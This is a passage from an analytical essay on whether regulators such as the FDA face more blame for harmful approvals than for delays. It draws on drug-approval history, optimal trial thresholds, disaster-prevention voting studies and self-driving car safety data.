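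To estimate the harm, Philipson and colleagues looked at drugs that companies submitted under PDUFA and later withdrew for safety reasons. They call 56,000 an extreme upper bound because they blamed PDUFA for every withdrawal and assumed that the drugs had helped nobody, two assumptions that exaggerate the harm. But the estimate leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings, and it depends on data about how many people each withdrawn drug injured. A later critique argues that these data were inappropriate and badly understated the damage. Its main example is Vioxx, a painkiller that its manufacturer withdrew after researchers found that it caused heart attacks. A single widely used drug can change the total substantially.

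In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, the published version of the study, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) point out that there was no agreed method for judging the FDA's own safety and effectiveness, even though it regulates about a fifth of American consumer spending. Their method at least puts the benefits and harms of faster approval on one scale, which counting drug withdrawals or late drugs cannot do.

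Faster reviews may still have done some harm. Olson linked longer reviews to fewer adverse reactions, but this does not show that faster reviews were a mistake, because a count of adverse reactions leaves out everyone the drugs helped in the extra months. Carpenter and his colleagues found more safety problems in drugs approved just before a deadline than in drugs approved at other times. That is evidence against rushing to meet a deadline, but not against quick reviews in general. The fees that paid for extra reviewers arrived together with the deadlines, and the reviewers may have done most of the good while the deadlines did some of the harm.

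By 2012, the lag that Wardell had described seemed to be over. Downing and colleagues compared the FDA with foreign regulators that year and found no clear sign that the United States was behind. The FDA's current review target for an ordinary drug is also less than a third of the average review time in 1979. Patients can still wait a long time for a newly discovered drug, however, because the trials before the review take much longer than the review itself. Comparisons between countries also cannot detect a delay that all of them share, such as one that would arise if every regulator asked for the same excessive evidence.

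### How much evidence should a drug need?

Another way to judge whether the FDA is too cautious is to calculate how much evidence it should demand. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) did this for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. They looked at the significance threshold of clinical trials, which usually gives an ineffective drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck. In an earlier version of the study, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) call this number arbitrary and say that trial designers borrowed it from other industries, especially manufacturing.

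A looser threshold lets more useless drugs through but rejects fewer good ones. To find the best balance, Montazerhodjat and Lo estimate how much each mistake would hurt patients:

1. They assume that an ineffective drug still has side effects, so approving it is a release error that harms everyone who takes it.
2. Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with the full burden of their disease. They estimate this burden from national data on how much death and disability each disease causes.
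3. They multiply the cost of each error by its probability and by the number of patients it would affect. They also count the harm to people who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial.
4. They then choose the size of the trial and the threshold that make the total expected cost as small as possible.

For pancreatic cancer, Isakov and colleagues found that the best threshold is between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times as loose as the usual one. Patients with advanced pancreatic cancer have so little time left that missing a drug that works harms them much more than the side effects of a useless one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold is between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, so the usual standard is slightly too lenient. The 2015 version of the paper gives the widely quoted 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, as well as 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver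 and 8.1 percent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

A simpler calculation shows what these thresholds imply. It is not from either version of the study. Suppose that half of all drugs that enter trials work, and that each trial is just large enough to detect 80 percent of the working ones at the usual threshold. If the trial stays the same size and only the threshold changes, the results are as follows:

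| Threshold | Useless drugs approved, out of 100 | Good drugs rejected, out of 100 | This threshold is best if a wrong approval costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1 | 29 | 11 times as much as a wrong rejection |
| 2.5% | 2 to 3 | 20 | 4.8 times as much |
| 8.1% | 8 | 8 | the same |
| 27.8% | 28 | 1 | a tenth as much |

On these assumptions, a regulator who uses 2.5 percent for every disease acts as though a wrong approval were nearly five times as bad as a wrong rejection. A reviewer might use 2.5 percent simply because everybody else does, rather than out of fear.

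The FDA also applies its standards less rigidly than the calculation assumes. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the agency accepts a higher risk that a drug will fail when patients are seriously ill and have few other treatments, so the true weight for pancreatic cancer may be lower than the formal threshold suggests. If the FDA announced a threshold of 27.8 percent, companies would also have a reason to test more drugs that are unlikely to work, since more than a quarter of useless drugs would pass. Fewer than half of the drugs in trials might then work, in which case the best threshold would be stricter.

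The result also depends on whose weighing of risks and benefits a researcher uses. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey that asked heart failure patients what risks they would accept from a medical device in return for longer life or better physical function. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best threshold was 3.2 percent, close to the usual 2.5. It could fall below 2.5 percent for riskier devices or more cautious patients. Device companies and the FDA paid for the study and employed some of its authors. The result suggests that the usual standard can be about right for a serious disease when patients can wait and have other treatments.

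### How much of the delay came from fear of blame?

Most of the time it takes to bring a drug to market passes before the company applies for FDA approval. Wardell reports that in 1976 a successful drug was approved nearly nine years after the company first asked to test it in people. Trials took about six of those years and the FDA's review took two and a half. The 1962 law would have required trials even if regulators had not feared blame.

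The effect of PDUFA suggests that staffing explained much of the review time. The median review time for standard drugs fell by about ten months after the FDA got more money and target dates, although the act did nothing to protect officials from blame for a harmful approval. If fear of approving a harmful drug had been the main reason for slow reviews, hiring more people should not have helped so much. The deadlines also gave officials a new reason to fear being late, so staffing may not explain the whole drop. But some of the old delay clearly came from applications waiting for a reviewer.

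Individual officials also affected the pace of approval. The FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while Britain kept getting them. Wardell says new managers in the responsible division then cleared the backlog. They worked under the same law as their predecessors, and a harmful approval would have embarrassed them just as much. If fear of blame alone had determined the pace, changing managers should have made little difference.

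Fear could have had more influence on the trials themselves, because the FDA decides how much evidence is enough. In 1969 the drug company Squibb wanted to test whether aspirin could prevent second heart attacks. According to Wardell, an FDA reviewer demanded more animal studies and the world's entire literature on aspirin, until Squibb gave up. Five years later, the government began a $16 million trial of the same idea. A reviewer afraid of being responsible for an injury might behave this way, but so might a stubborn one. Wardell blames both individual reviewers and constant outside pressure on the FDA to be too strict.

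None of these studies measured how much faster officials would have decided if people had blamed them as much for delaying a good drug as for approving a harmful one. The statements by Schmidt and Miller make it likely that fear of blame slowed some decisions, and the effect may have been large for particular drugs. But it is a mistake to attribute the whole drug lag, or every death in Kazman's calculations, to that fear. Now that the FDA aims to finish a review in six to ten months, fear can cause less delay at that stage. If it still causes many deaths, it probably does so earlier, when officials ask for longer trials than a drug needs or companies abandon a drug because they expect officials to ask for such trials.

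## Have FDA officials been punished for approvals and spared for delays?

In October 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, told the National Press Club in Washington that he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency's failure to approve a new drug. He said hearings criticising it for approving drugs had been too frequent to count. He thought his staff could not miss the message, and he called the congressional pressure to reject drugs "intense". Henninger quotes part of this passage but dates it to 1972. Schmidt ran the FDA from July 1973 to November 1976, according to Citeline's obituary, *Former FDA Commissioner Alexander "Mac" Schmidt (1930-1991)*.

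Schmidt was roughly right about Congress in 1974. But Congress has since looked into delays too, and approvals that turned out badly have led to hearings and new laws more often than to dismissals. The clearest case of an FDA official losing his job over one product came in 2025, after he tried to stop its sale.

### Was Schmidt right about Congress?

Two months before the speech, Schmidt had testified at a hearing on how the FDA approves drugs, transcribed in the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974). Senator Edward Kennedy opened by saying that some critics thought the agency's slowness deprived Americans of treatments already available in other countries, while others thought it was letting unsafe and useless drugs through. Schmidt noted in his written statement that the FDA had testified to another subcommittee in February 1973 about drugs that Americans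 could not get. So Congress had asked about unavailable drugs at least twice, although neither hearing was an inquiry into the refusal of one particular drug.

When a particular drug did come up, a senator defended the FDA's refusal and pressed a drug company executive, rather than the agency, to explain himself. Murray Weiner was a vice president at Merrell, the company whose thalidomide application Frances Kelsey had held up. He complained that Americans could not buy oxprenolol, a beta-blocker on sale in Europe. Senator Gaylord Nelson replied that researchers had linked a similar drug, practolol, to cancer in animals and that two expert committees had advised against releasing either drug, and he asked whether Weiner would overrule such a warning. Weiner said that other experts disagreed, and that the FDA was accepting a certain loss to avoid a doubtful danger.

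Inside the FDA, however, the pressure may have been to approve drugs. Eleven current and former employees, most of them doctors who reviewed drugs, testified under subpoena on the first day. They said managers never overturned their recommendations to approve a drug and questioned them only when they recommended rejection. According to Kennedy, all eleven had opposed approving drugs, and managers had then moved them out of their fields. One was John Nestor, a paediatrician who had reportedly done less than three months' work in two years. About a decade earlier, Time magazine had reported his testimony to another Senate subcommittee that the FDA approved too many drugs too fast.

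Schmidt replied that managers transfer people for many reasons, including incompetence, and promised to investigate. Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's drug bureau, said he signed both approvals and rejections and took the same care over each. But he conceded that the system had been lopsided in the 1960s, when an approval needed the commissioner's signature but a junior official could sign a rejection. Only approvals therefore put the reputation of the agency's most prominent official at risk.

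If the eleven were telling the truth, a reviewer who rejected a drug could suffer for it at work, even though Congress would never call a hearing about it. Schmidt's remark is about Congress, and writers who quote it as a description of everyone's incentives at the FDA apply it too broadly. It is also unclear whether congressional pressure explains the agency's caution. In his written statement, Schmidt defended that caution as a policy, saying that in difficult cases "we will knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety". He also thought it did little harm, since he knew of only one important treatment, salmon calcitonin for a bone disease, that Americans lacked and could not replace with something as good.

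Schmidt's claim soon went out of date. Around 1980 the GAO, Congress's auditors, reported on slow approvals and listed drugs that had reached patients abroad years earlier. Propranolol, for example, was available for high blood pressure in Britain more than seven years before it was in the United States. The auditors blamed vague guidelines, scientific disagreements and slow replies to companies, and said that the industry had caused some of the delay. This was an official inquiry into failure to approve drugs, but it criticised procedures, and no family testified that a named official had caused a relative's death.

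### Who paid for Vioxx and aducanumab?

Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after five years on sale. That November, David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, told the Senate Finance Committee that the drug might have caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. His superiors disputed the estimate. He also said the agency could not protect the country from another Vioxx.

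In March 2005 a Senate committee held another hearing, on whether the agency was "up to the challenge" (U.S. Senate, *FDA's Drug Approval Process*, 2005). At a House hearing in February 2007, a former FDA employee, David Ross, said that supervisors discouraged disagreement and ignored safety warnings to rush drugs to market. FDAnews' *Aggressive 'Culture of Approval' Harms FDA Drug Review Process, Witnesses Say* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley cited Vioxx and Ketek, an antibiotic, as evidence that the agency put public safety last. The following year a congressman from Michigan called for the commissioner to resign. Not everyone in Congress wanted a crackdown, and a speaker at another Senate hearing warned that overreacting could be as dangerous as doing nothing.

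Congress passed a law in September 2007 that let the FDA order companies to study a drug's safety after approval, change its label or restrict how doctors prescribe it. Previously the agency often had to negotiate for these measures. An earlier proposal, described by the Center for Effective Government, would have given other officials the same status as the managers who approve drugs. The law did not go that far, and it gave the FDA more power rather than punishing it.

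Merck paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the Vioxx lawsuits. The FDA did not publicly dismiss anyone for approving the drug. Its commissioner, Lester Crawford, resigned in 2005 and later pleaded guilty to hiding shares in companies the agency regulated, a matter unrelated to Vioxx. The officials who had handled the drug faced hostile questions and public embarrassment, which a reviewer might well dread, though less serious than losing a career.

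The approval of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, drew blame much sooner. In November 2020 none of the FDA's eleven outside advisers thought the main evidence showed that the drug worked. The agency approved it anyway in June 2021, because the drug removed protein deposits from the brain, which seemed reasonably likely to help patients. Three of the advisers resigned in protest. The acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, asked for an independent investigation into her staff's contacts with the manufacturer, Biogen. In December 2022 two House committees reported that the approval had been full of irregularities and that FDA staff had worked too closely with the company.

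The committees mainly criticised how the FDA had made the decision and did not wait for a count of injured patients. Few people took aducanumab, because Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, would pay for it only in clinical trials. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024. Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA office responsible for aducanumab, left in early 2023, but the agency did not present his departure as a penalty. The only people who clearly resigned because of the approval were advisers who had opposed it.

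Congress may also scrutinize approvals less than it did in Schmidt's time. Public Citizen, which usually wants stricter regulation, complained in the late 2000s that oversight hearings had fallen to a "perilously low level" compared with the 1970s and 1980s.

### What did patients win by protesting?

AIDS activists were the first patients to make delay a public scandal. By the time they surrounded the FDA's headquarters in October 1988, they had smuggled unapproved drugs in from Mexico and disrupted scientific conferences. Henninger says newspapers, which had long supported the agency's caution, began to take the patients' side.

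Later that month, the FDA announced rules to speed up drug approval, but it had already begun to change. In March 1987 it had approved AZT, the first drug against HIV, within two years of the discovery that it worked. A committee set up by Vice President George H. W. Bush later concluded that people with a life-threatening disease and no other treatment were entitled to take greater risks. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, FDA officials strongly resisted the committee's recommendations. The activists changed the agency's rules but did not force out the officials who had enforced the old ones.

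In 2016 patients and their families won approval for eteplirsen, which treats some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the muscles and usually kills by early adulthood. The main study was tiny and compared the treated boys with earlier patients instead of a placebo group. In April, parents and boys in wheelchairs filled a meeting of the FDA's advisers and pleaded for the drug. The advisers voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the evidence was not good enough. One adviser who voted against approval had said that the drug "definitely works". That summer's Cato article treats the case as a plain delay error and accuses the FDA of framing its questions to get the answer it wanted.

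That September the FDA approved eteplirsen. Woodcock, then head of its drug centre, overruled her own reviewers. They had found that treatment raised a missing muscle protein from 0.16 percent of the normal level to 0.44 percent, and they doubted that such a small rise would help anybody. Ellis Unger, who had overseen the review, appealed to the commissioner and lost. The FDA asked the manufacturer, Sarepta, for another trial to confirm the benefit, but Sarepta still had not finished it years later. The decision did no obvious harm to Woodcock's career, and she was acting commissioner by 2021.

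In 2018 Congress went further with the Right to Try Act, a very public rebuke to the FDA for delay that took little power from the agency. The law lets people with life-threatening diseases ask a company for a drug that has passed only the first stage of human testing, without the FDA's permission. It also limits how the FDA can use bad results from these patients against a drug. One of its sponsors, Senator Ron Johnson, said he wanted to reduce the agency's power over people's lives. Few patients have used the law, partly because companies may refuse and partly because the FDA already granted about 99 percent of requests under an older scheme.

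### The official who stopped Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, also made by Sarepta. The FDA approved it for young boys in 2023. A year later Peter Marks, who headed the FDA centre responsible for vaccines and gene therapies, overruled his staff and extended the approval to most older patients. In 2025 two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. A man in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy also died of liver failure.

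By then Vinay Prasad had Marks's job. On July 18 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, and the company refused, then agreed. Families and conservative commentators protested, and on July 28 the agency said that boys who could still walk could receive the treatment again. Prasad was out of his job the next day. KIOS's *Trump administration's embattled FDA vaccine chief is leaving for the second time* (2026) says he had angered biotech executives, patient groups and conservative allies of President Trump. He returned less than two weeks later, backed by the health secretary and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary.

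Prasad lost his job after the Elevidys pause, which people who think officials suffer only for approving harmful products would not have expected. The deaths were recent and easy to trace to the product, while nobody could say which boys would lose muscle because of a few weeks' delay. But the boys waiting for Elevidys had parents who knew what they were waiting for. The pause was probably not the only reason he lost his job, since some of the attacks on him concerned his past political statements. In November 2025 the FDA restricted Elevidys to patients who can walk and added its strongest warning about liver damage, which suggests that much of his concern was justified.

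### The fights of 2026

Prasad's second departure followed a longer list of complaints. In February 2026 he refused to let the FDA review Moderna's new flu vaccine. Moderna made the refusal public, and a week later the agency agreed to review the vaccine. The FDA also asked uniQure, a small company, for a new trial of its gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder that affects about 40,000 Americans. The therapy goes directly into the brain, so some patients in the trial would have had sham surgery. UniQure said the request contradicted the agency's earlier advice. KIOS reports that the FDA then held an unusual press conference, at which an unnamed official called the original study "stone cold negative". BioSpace's *FDA’s Prasad To Depart FDA Following Tumultuous Term as CBER Chief* reports that a congressman identified the official as Prasad.

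The Senate's committee on ageing held a hearing that month about treatments for rare diseases. Straight Arrow News' *Physician tells Senate* describes testimony from doctors, patient advocates and biotech executives. Jeremy Schmahmann, a neurologist, said dealing with the FDA was "like talking to a brick wall". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand accused the agency of changing its demands too late and asking for impractical studies. Schmidt had said he could find no hearing of this kind. News that Prasad was leaving came eight days after the hearing.

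Some figures supported the critics. An industry representative quoted in BioSpace's *Rare Disease Leaders Call for Regulatory Clarity* said that Prasad's centre had approved five drugs for rare diseases in 2025 and rejected four. That is a 44 percent rejection rate, compared with about 10 percent in earlier years. Nine decisions is a very small sample, but if each had a 10 percent chance of rejection, four or more rejections would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The centre had probably become stricter, unless the applications had become worse. These figures don't show whether it was too strict, because nobody yet knows how many of the four rejected drugs work.

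Prasad's departure may also have had causes other than drug delays. Makary said that Prasad had planned to stay only a year, and the FDA was investigating complaints that he bullied his staff. Yet many in the industry blamed him for the delays. One opinion article, BioSpace's *Rare Disease Patients Can’t Wait for Regulatory Process*, counts 23 rejection letters to makers of rare-disease treatments since the start of 2025 and says that Prasad could have changed course but chose not to.

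Makary was in trouble too. The White House had summoned him within days of the Moderna refusal. In early May, *Paranoia, Turmoil and Backlash* (Cohrs Zhang, Nix and colleagues, 2026) described staff clashes and an industry backlash, and reported that insiders thought he could lose his job after one more mistake. He resigned that month, but he faced so many complaints that his resignation is weak evidence about punishment for delay. The agency had also been losing leaders for other reasons. Axios' *FDA reaches "tipping point" after high-level departures* (2025) reports that Richard Pazdur left abruptly three weeks after becoming the fourth head of the drug centre in a single year. The Cato article had listed Pazdur among the FDA's "Dr. No's", though it said that he sped up approvals of cancer drugs after his wife developed the disease.

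Kyle Diamantas, who succeeded Makary as acting commissioner, resigned effective December 4, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). The government named Sara Brenner to replace him, and *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term. Meanwhile, the agency has tried to placate its critics. In October it announced a new plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs, which *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) describes as part of a wider "reset".

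### A pause that critics called deadly

In April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended halting use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine. Six women among the about 6.8 million people vaccinated were known to have developed rare blood clots in the brain, and one of them had died. Critics argued that Covid was far more dangerous than the vaccine, and that the halt would scare people away from the other vaccines too.

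The agencies ended the pause after ten days. By then they knew of 15 cases and three deaths. Polls showed that public confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine had dropped sharply, but it is harder to tell whether the pause reduced vaccination overall, because demand was already weakening and most people could get a different vaccine. A year later, after nine deaths from the clots, the FDA limited the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another.

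The officials responsible faced a lot of criticism but kept their jobs. Their critics were mostly doctors and commentators who had calculated the risks. No family could show that a relative had caught Covid because of those ten days, and nobody had formed a group to demand this vaccine when others were available nearby.

### Which delays draw blame?

The patients who campaigned hardest knew which product they wanted and were already in contact with one another. Parents of boys with Duchenne can find each other through clinics and charities, but people who will have a heart attack next year can't organise because they don't know they will have one.

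Critics can point to a drug's approval abroad, but that seems to matter less than whether patients are organised. In the early 1970s Americans lacked dozens of drugs that British patients could get, and hardly any patients complained. American families fought for eteplirsen and Elevidys, both of which European regulators turned down.

A company with money at stake can supply lawyers, data and publicity. Moderna got the FDA to reverse its refusal in a week, even though patients weren't demanding that particular vaccine. But the Cato article points out that drug companies usually give in quietly, because they don't want to antagonise the FDA or alarm investors. A small company whose survival depends on one drug has less reason to keep quiet.

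FDA officials may escape blame for a delay if no patients protest, even when a company objects and the product is already approved abroad. In RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, two doctors complain about delays to medical software that uses AI, citing a review in which 97 percent of such devices for eye disease were available in the European Union and 8 percent in the United States. Harrison.ai, a company with which both have ties, sells a chest X-ray system that can identify 124 findings in its version sold abroad but only five in its US version. The FDA rejected the company's petition for an easier route to approval. Patients did not protest, presumably because those the software would have helped don't know they missed anything.

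People who would have benefited from drugs that companies never developed have the least voice. Investors represent their interests to some extent. A fund of biotech shares fell more than 5 percent when Prasad took charge of his centre, and a patient advocate told Straight Arrow News that unpredictable decisions frighten investors away from the whole field. But investors are a poor substitute for future patients, since they also make money from approved drugs that don't work.

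### Can pressure for speed cause release errors?

Pressure from desperate patients does not depend on whether the drug is any good. In the simple model of blame from earlier, an official who holds back a product gets blamed only if it was good. Suppose instead that patients blame her for any refusal, because they can't afford to wait and find out, and call this blame *R*. Approval still brings blame *A* only if the drug is bad, so she approves when

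(1 − *p*) × *A* < *R*

If *R* is 0.4 and *A* is 0.8, she approves any drug with more than a 50 percent chance of being good. If *R* rises to 0.8, she approves every drug that has any chance of being good, so the evidence no longer affects her decision.

For a fatal disease, *A* may also be small. If a boy with muscular dystrophy takes a drug that doesn't work, he gets worse, as everyone expected, and his parents can't know that he would have done as well without it. An ineffective drug's failure can therefore be as hard to see as a delay error. Schmidt gave an example at the 1974 hearing. In the 1940s and 1950s, doctors gave pregnant women a hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. It didn't work, which proper trials could easily have shown, and in 1971 a researcher found that it had caused cancer in some of their daughters.

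Organised pressure has probably contributed to some weak approvals. Patient groups campaigned for aducanumab and eteplirsen, and the FDA approved both despite its advisers' doubts. It also extended Elevidys's approval over its reviewers' objections, and boys who would not otherwise have received the drug died. But the FDA still refused many rare-disease treatments in 2025 and 2026 despite furious opposition from patients and companies.

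Outsiders could judge these refusals better if they could read the agency's reasons. When the FDA turns down a drug, it sends the company a letter listing the problems. For decades it kept most of these letters secret, so companies could give patients and investors whatever account suited them. The agency began publishing the letters in 2025. But in November 2026, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that it seemed to have stopped, and to have also paused Makary's program for very fast reviews.

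## Does delay escape blame in other fields?

The FDA drew blame for delay mostly when organised patients knew which drug they were waiting for. After a flood or hurricane, people can tell what was missing without organising, and they readily blame officials who did too little. But they give officials hardly any credit for preventing such harm. Self-driving cars fit the FDA critics' account more closely. In California, one crash helped destroy a large company, while officials elsewhere who keep driverless cars off their streets seem to have faced no consequences.

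### Do voters reward prevention?

A government can spend money before a disaster, for example on flood defences, or afterwards on helping victims. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined which kind of spending wins votes. They compared each county's results in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there in the three years before each election. They allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, so their estimates depend on whether a county moved towards the president's party when spending there rose.

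Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's share of the county's vote rose by about 0.77 percentage points. On average, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra dollar spent on preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within a single election cycle. Flood defences last for years, and when Healy and Malhotra included later savings, adjusted for interest and wear, the total rose to about $15. These are averages, and the next project might save less if the government had already built the most urgent ones. Even so, between 1985 and 2004 the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

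Voters did not reward prevention projects even when they started and finished within one presidential term, which suggests that the problem is not just that the benefits arrive after the president who funded them has left office. Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. It is easier to credit the government for a cheque than for prevention, because a family whose house stays dry can't easily tell whether the government protected it.

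Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. They asked 2,932 American adults which spending should come first, and 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent relief. They also described a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. They found some support for this in real votes, since voters approved nine of the eleven state referendums on disaster preparedness they examined, compared with about three quarters of other referendums.

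The two studies can both be right. Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had done, and a referendum describes what the money is for. But few voters know how much Washington spent on flood defences in their county. People may value prevention and still fail to reward it because they never hear about it. Gilens and colleagues also cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. A politician who makes this mistake will neglect prevention even where voters would have been grateful for it.

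### Who took the blame for Hurricane Katrina?

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005. The levees around New Orleans failed, well over a thousand people died, and television showed survivors waiting days for food and rescue. In a national poll reported in Outside the Beltway's *Poll*, 67 percent of Americans said the federal government had not been adequately prepared and 75 percent said the same of state and local governments, but only 44 percent blamed President Bush.

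Michael Brown, who ran the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), resigned two weeks after Hurricane Katrina. His superior, Michael Chertoff, had more power to act but kept his job until 2009. According to SourceWatch's *Hurricane Katrina*, which relies on press reports of federal documents, Chertoff could have sent in federal agencies without waiting for a request from the state.

Malhotra and Kuo (2006), in *Assigning Blame*, surveyed 397 American adults about who was responsible for the deaths and damage from Hurricane Katrina. They varied whether people saw the officials' political parties and job titles, to test whether people assigned blame based on party loyalty or more relevant facts. In a job-title experiment that Malhotra (2008) describes in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, Republicans and Democrats changed their views in the same direction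 when they learned each official's job. This suggests that people care whose duty it was to act, even when they disagree about politics.

Katrina is strong evidence that officials can't always avoid blame by doing nothing. After a visible disaster people expect action, as they did from football coaches whose teams had lost in the research on action bias. But this kind of blame may come too late to encourage preparation. Suppose a president neglects a levee that has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. The chance that it fails during eight years in office is about 8 percent, so the president will probably leave before it does. If the president repairs the levee and no flood comes, voters may think the money was wasted. Anyone who paused an AI model and so prevented an attack would face the same problem.

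### What would it cost to wait for near-perfect cars?

Road deaths, unlike hurricanes, happen every day. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. That year Mark Rosekind, the chief federal regulator of road safety, warned against holding back self-driving cars until they were perfect, asking, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the think tank RAND, tried to answer his question in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

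They built a model that compares releasing self-driving cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are much safer. In their main example, the two policies lead to these results:

| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
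| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting therefore results in about 520,000 more deaths. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 possible futures that Kalra and Groves modeled.

This result depends on the model's inputs. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the model does not predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve. Users must supply those figures and others, such as how much people will drive and whether older cars can receive improvements. The most important assumption is that the cars become safer by driving more, so early release speeds up the learning. If companies could learn as much from simulations or small test fleets, waiting would do less harm. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded a company that develops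 self-driving vehicles, and says that neither he nor the company influenced the research.

The early benefits would be small, which makes release hard to defend politically. Suppose self-driving cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers covered 1 percent of all American miles. If deaths were spread evenly across all miles, human drivers would have killed about 370 people a year on that 1 percent, and the self-driving cars would kill about 333. Reporters could name the people killed, but nobody could tell which 37 people had been saved. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. She thought the cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

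### How safe are driverless cars now?

The cars in RAND's example were for sale to the public, but most driverless cars on American roads belong to taxi fleets. The largest fleet belongs to Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's safety record is much better than the 10 percent improvement RAND assumed.

Waymo's researchers produced most of the peer-reviewed evidence. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews two of their earlier studies. The first, from 2024, covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver and found 80 percent fewer crashes with reported injuries than human drivers would have had. The second, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo, found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

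In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an analysis of federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police than human drivers did, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The analysis was not completely independent of Waymo, because only the company could tell IIHS how far its cars had driven. Companies must report crashes to the federal government, but not mileage.

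The comparison has other weaknesses. IIHS had to judge which minor collisions a human driver would have reported. Waymo's crash rate was 35 percent lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco but 4 percent higher in Austin, where its cars had driven too little for a reliable estimate. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the cars did not use highways, and that half of their crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Serious injuries are less likely on slow streets, whoever is driving.

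Critics also object that the average human driver may be drunk or distracted, or may have an old car without automatic braking. Old cars seem to explain little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers in general, and 90 percent lower than for people driving the newest cars.

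In its latest figures, which cover 271 million miles to the end of June 2026, Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. Deaths alone are too rare for a firm comparison. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so at the 2016 death toll human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles. It can also be unclear whether a driverless car was to blame for a death. *Data*, a news article about Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him.

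### How safe do people want them to be?

People want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers before they accept them. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu gave 499 people descriptions of traffic risks, some from human drivers and others from self-driving cars, and asked whether each was acceptable. By comparing risks that equal shares of people accepted, Liu, Yang and Xu concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerated. Half of the participants wanted the risk to be about a hundred times lower than the current risk on the roads.

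Four times as safe as human drivers means 75 percent fewer deaths or injuries. Kalra and Groves modeled waiting for that level as one version of the policy of delay. If their model is right, waiting until the public finds the cars tolerable could lead to many avoidable deaths. Waymo may already meet this lower demand for injuries, since 81 percent fewer injury crashes is about five times as safe. Nobody has shown that any car meets the higher demand.

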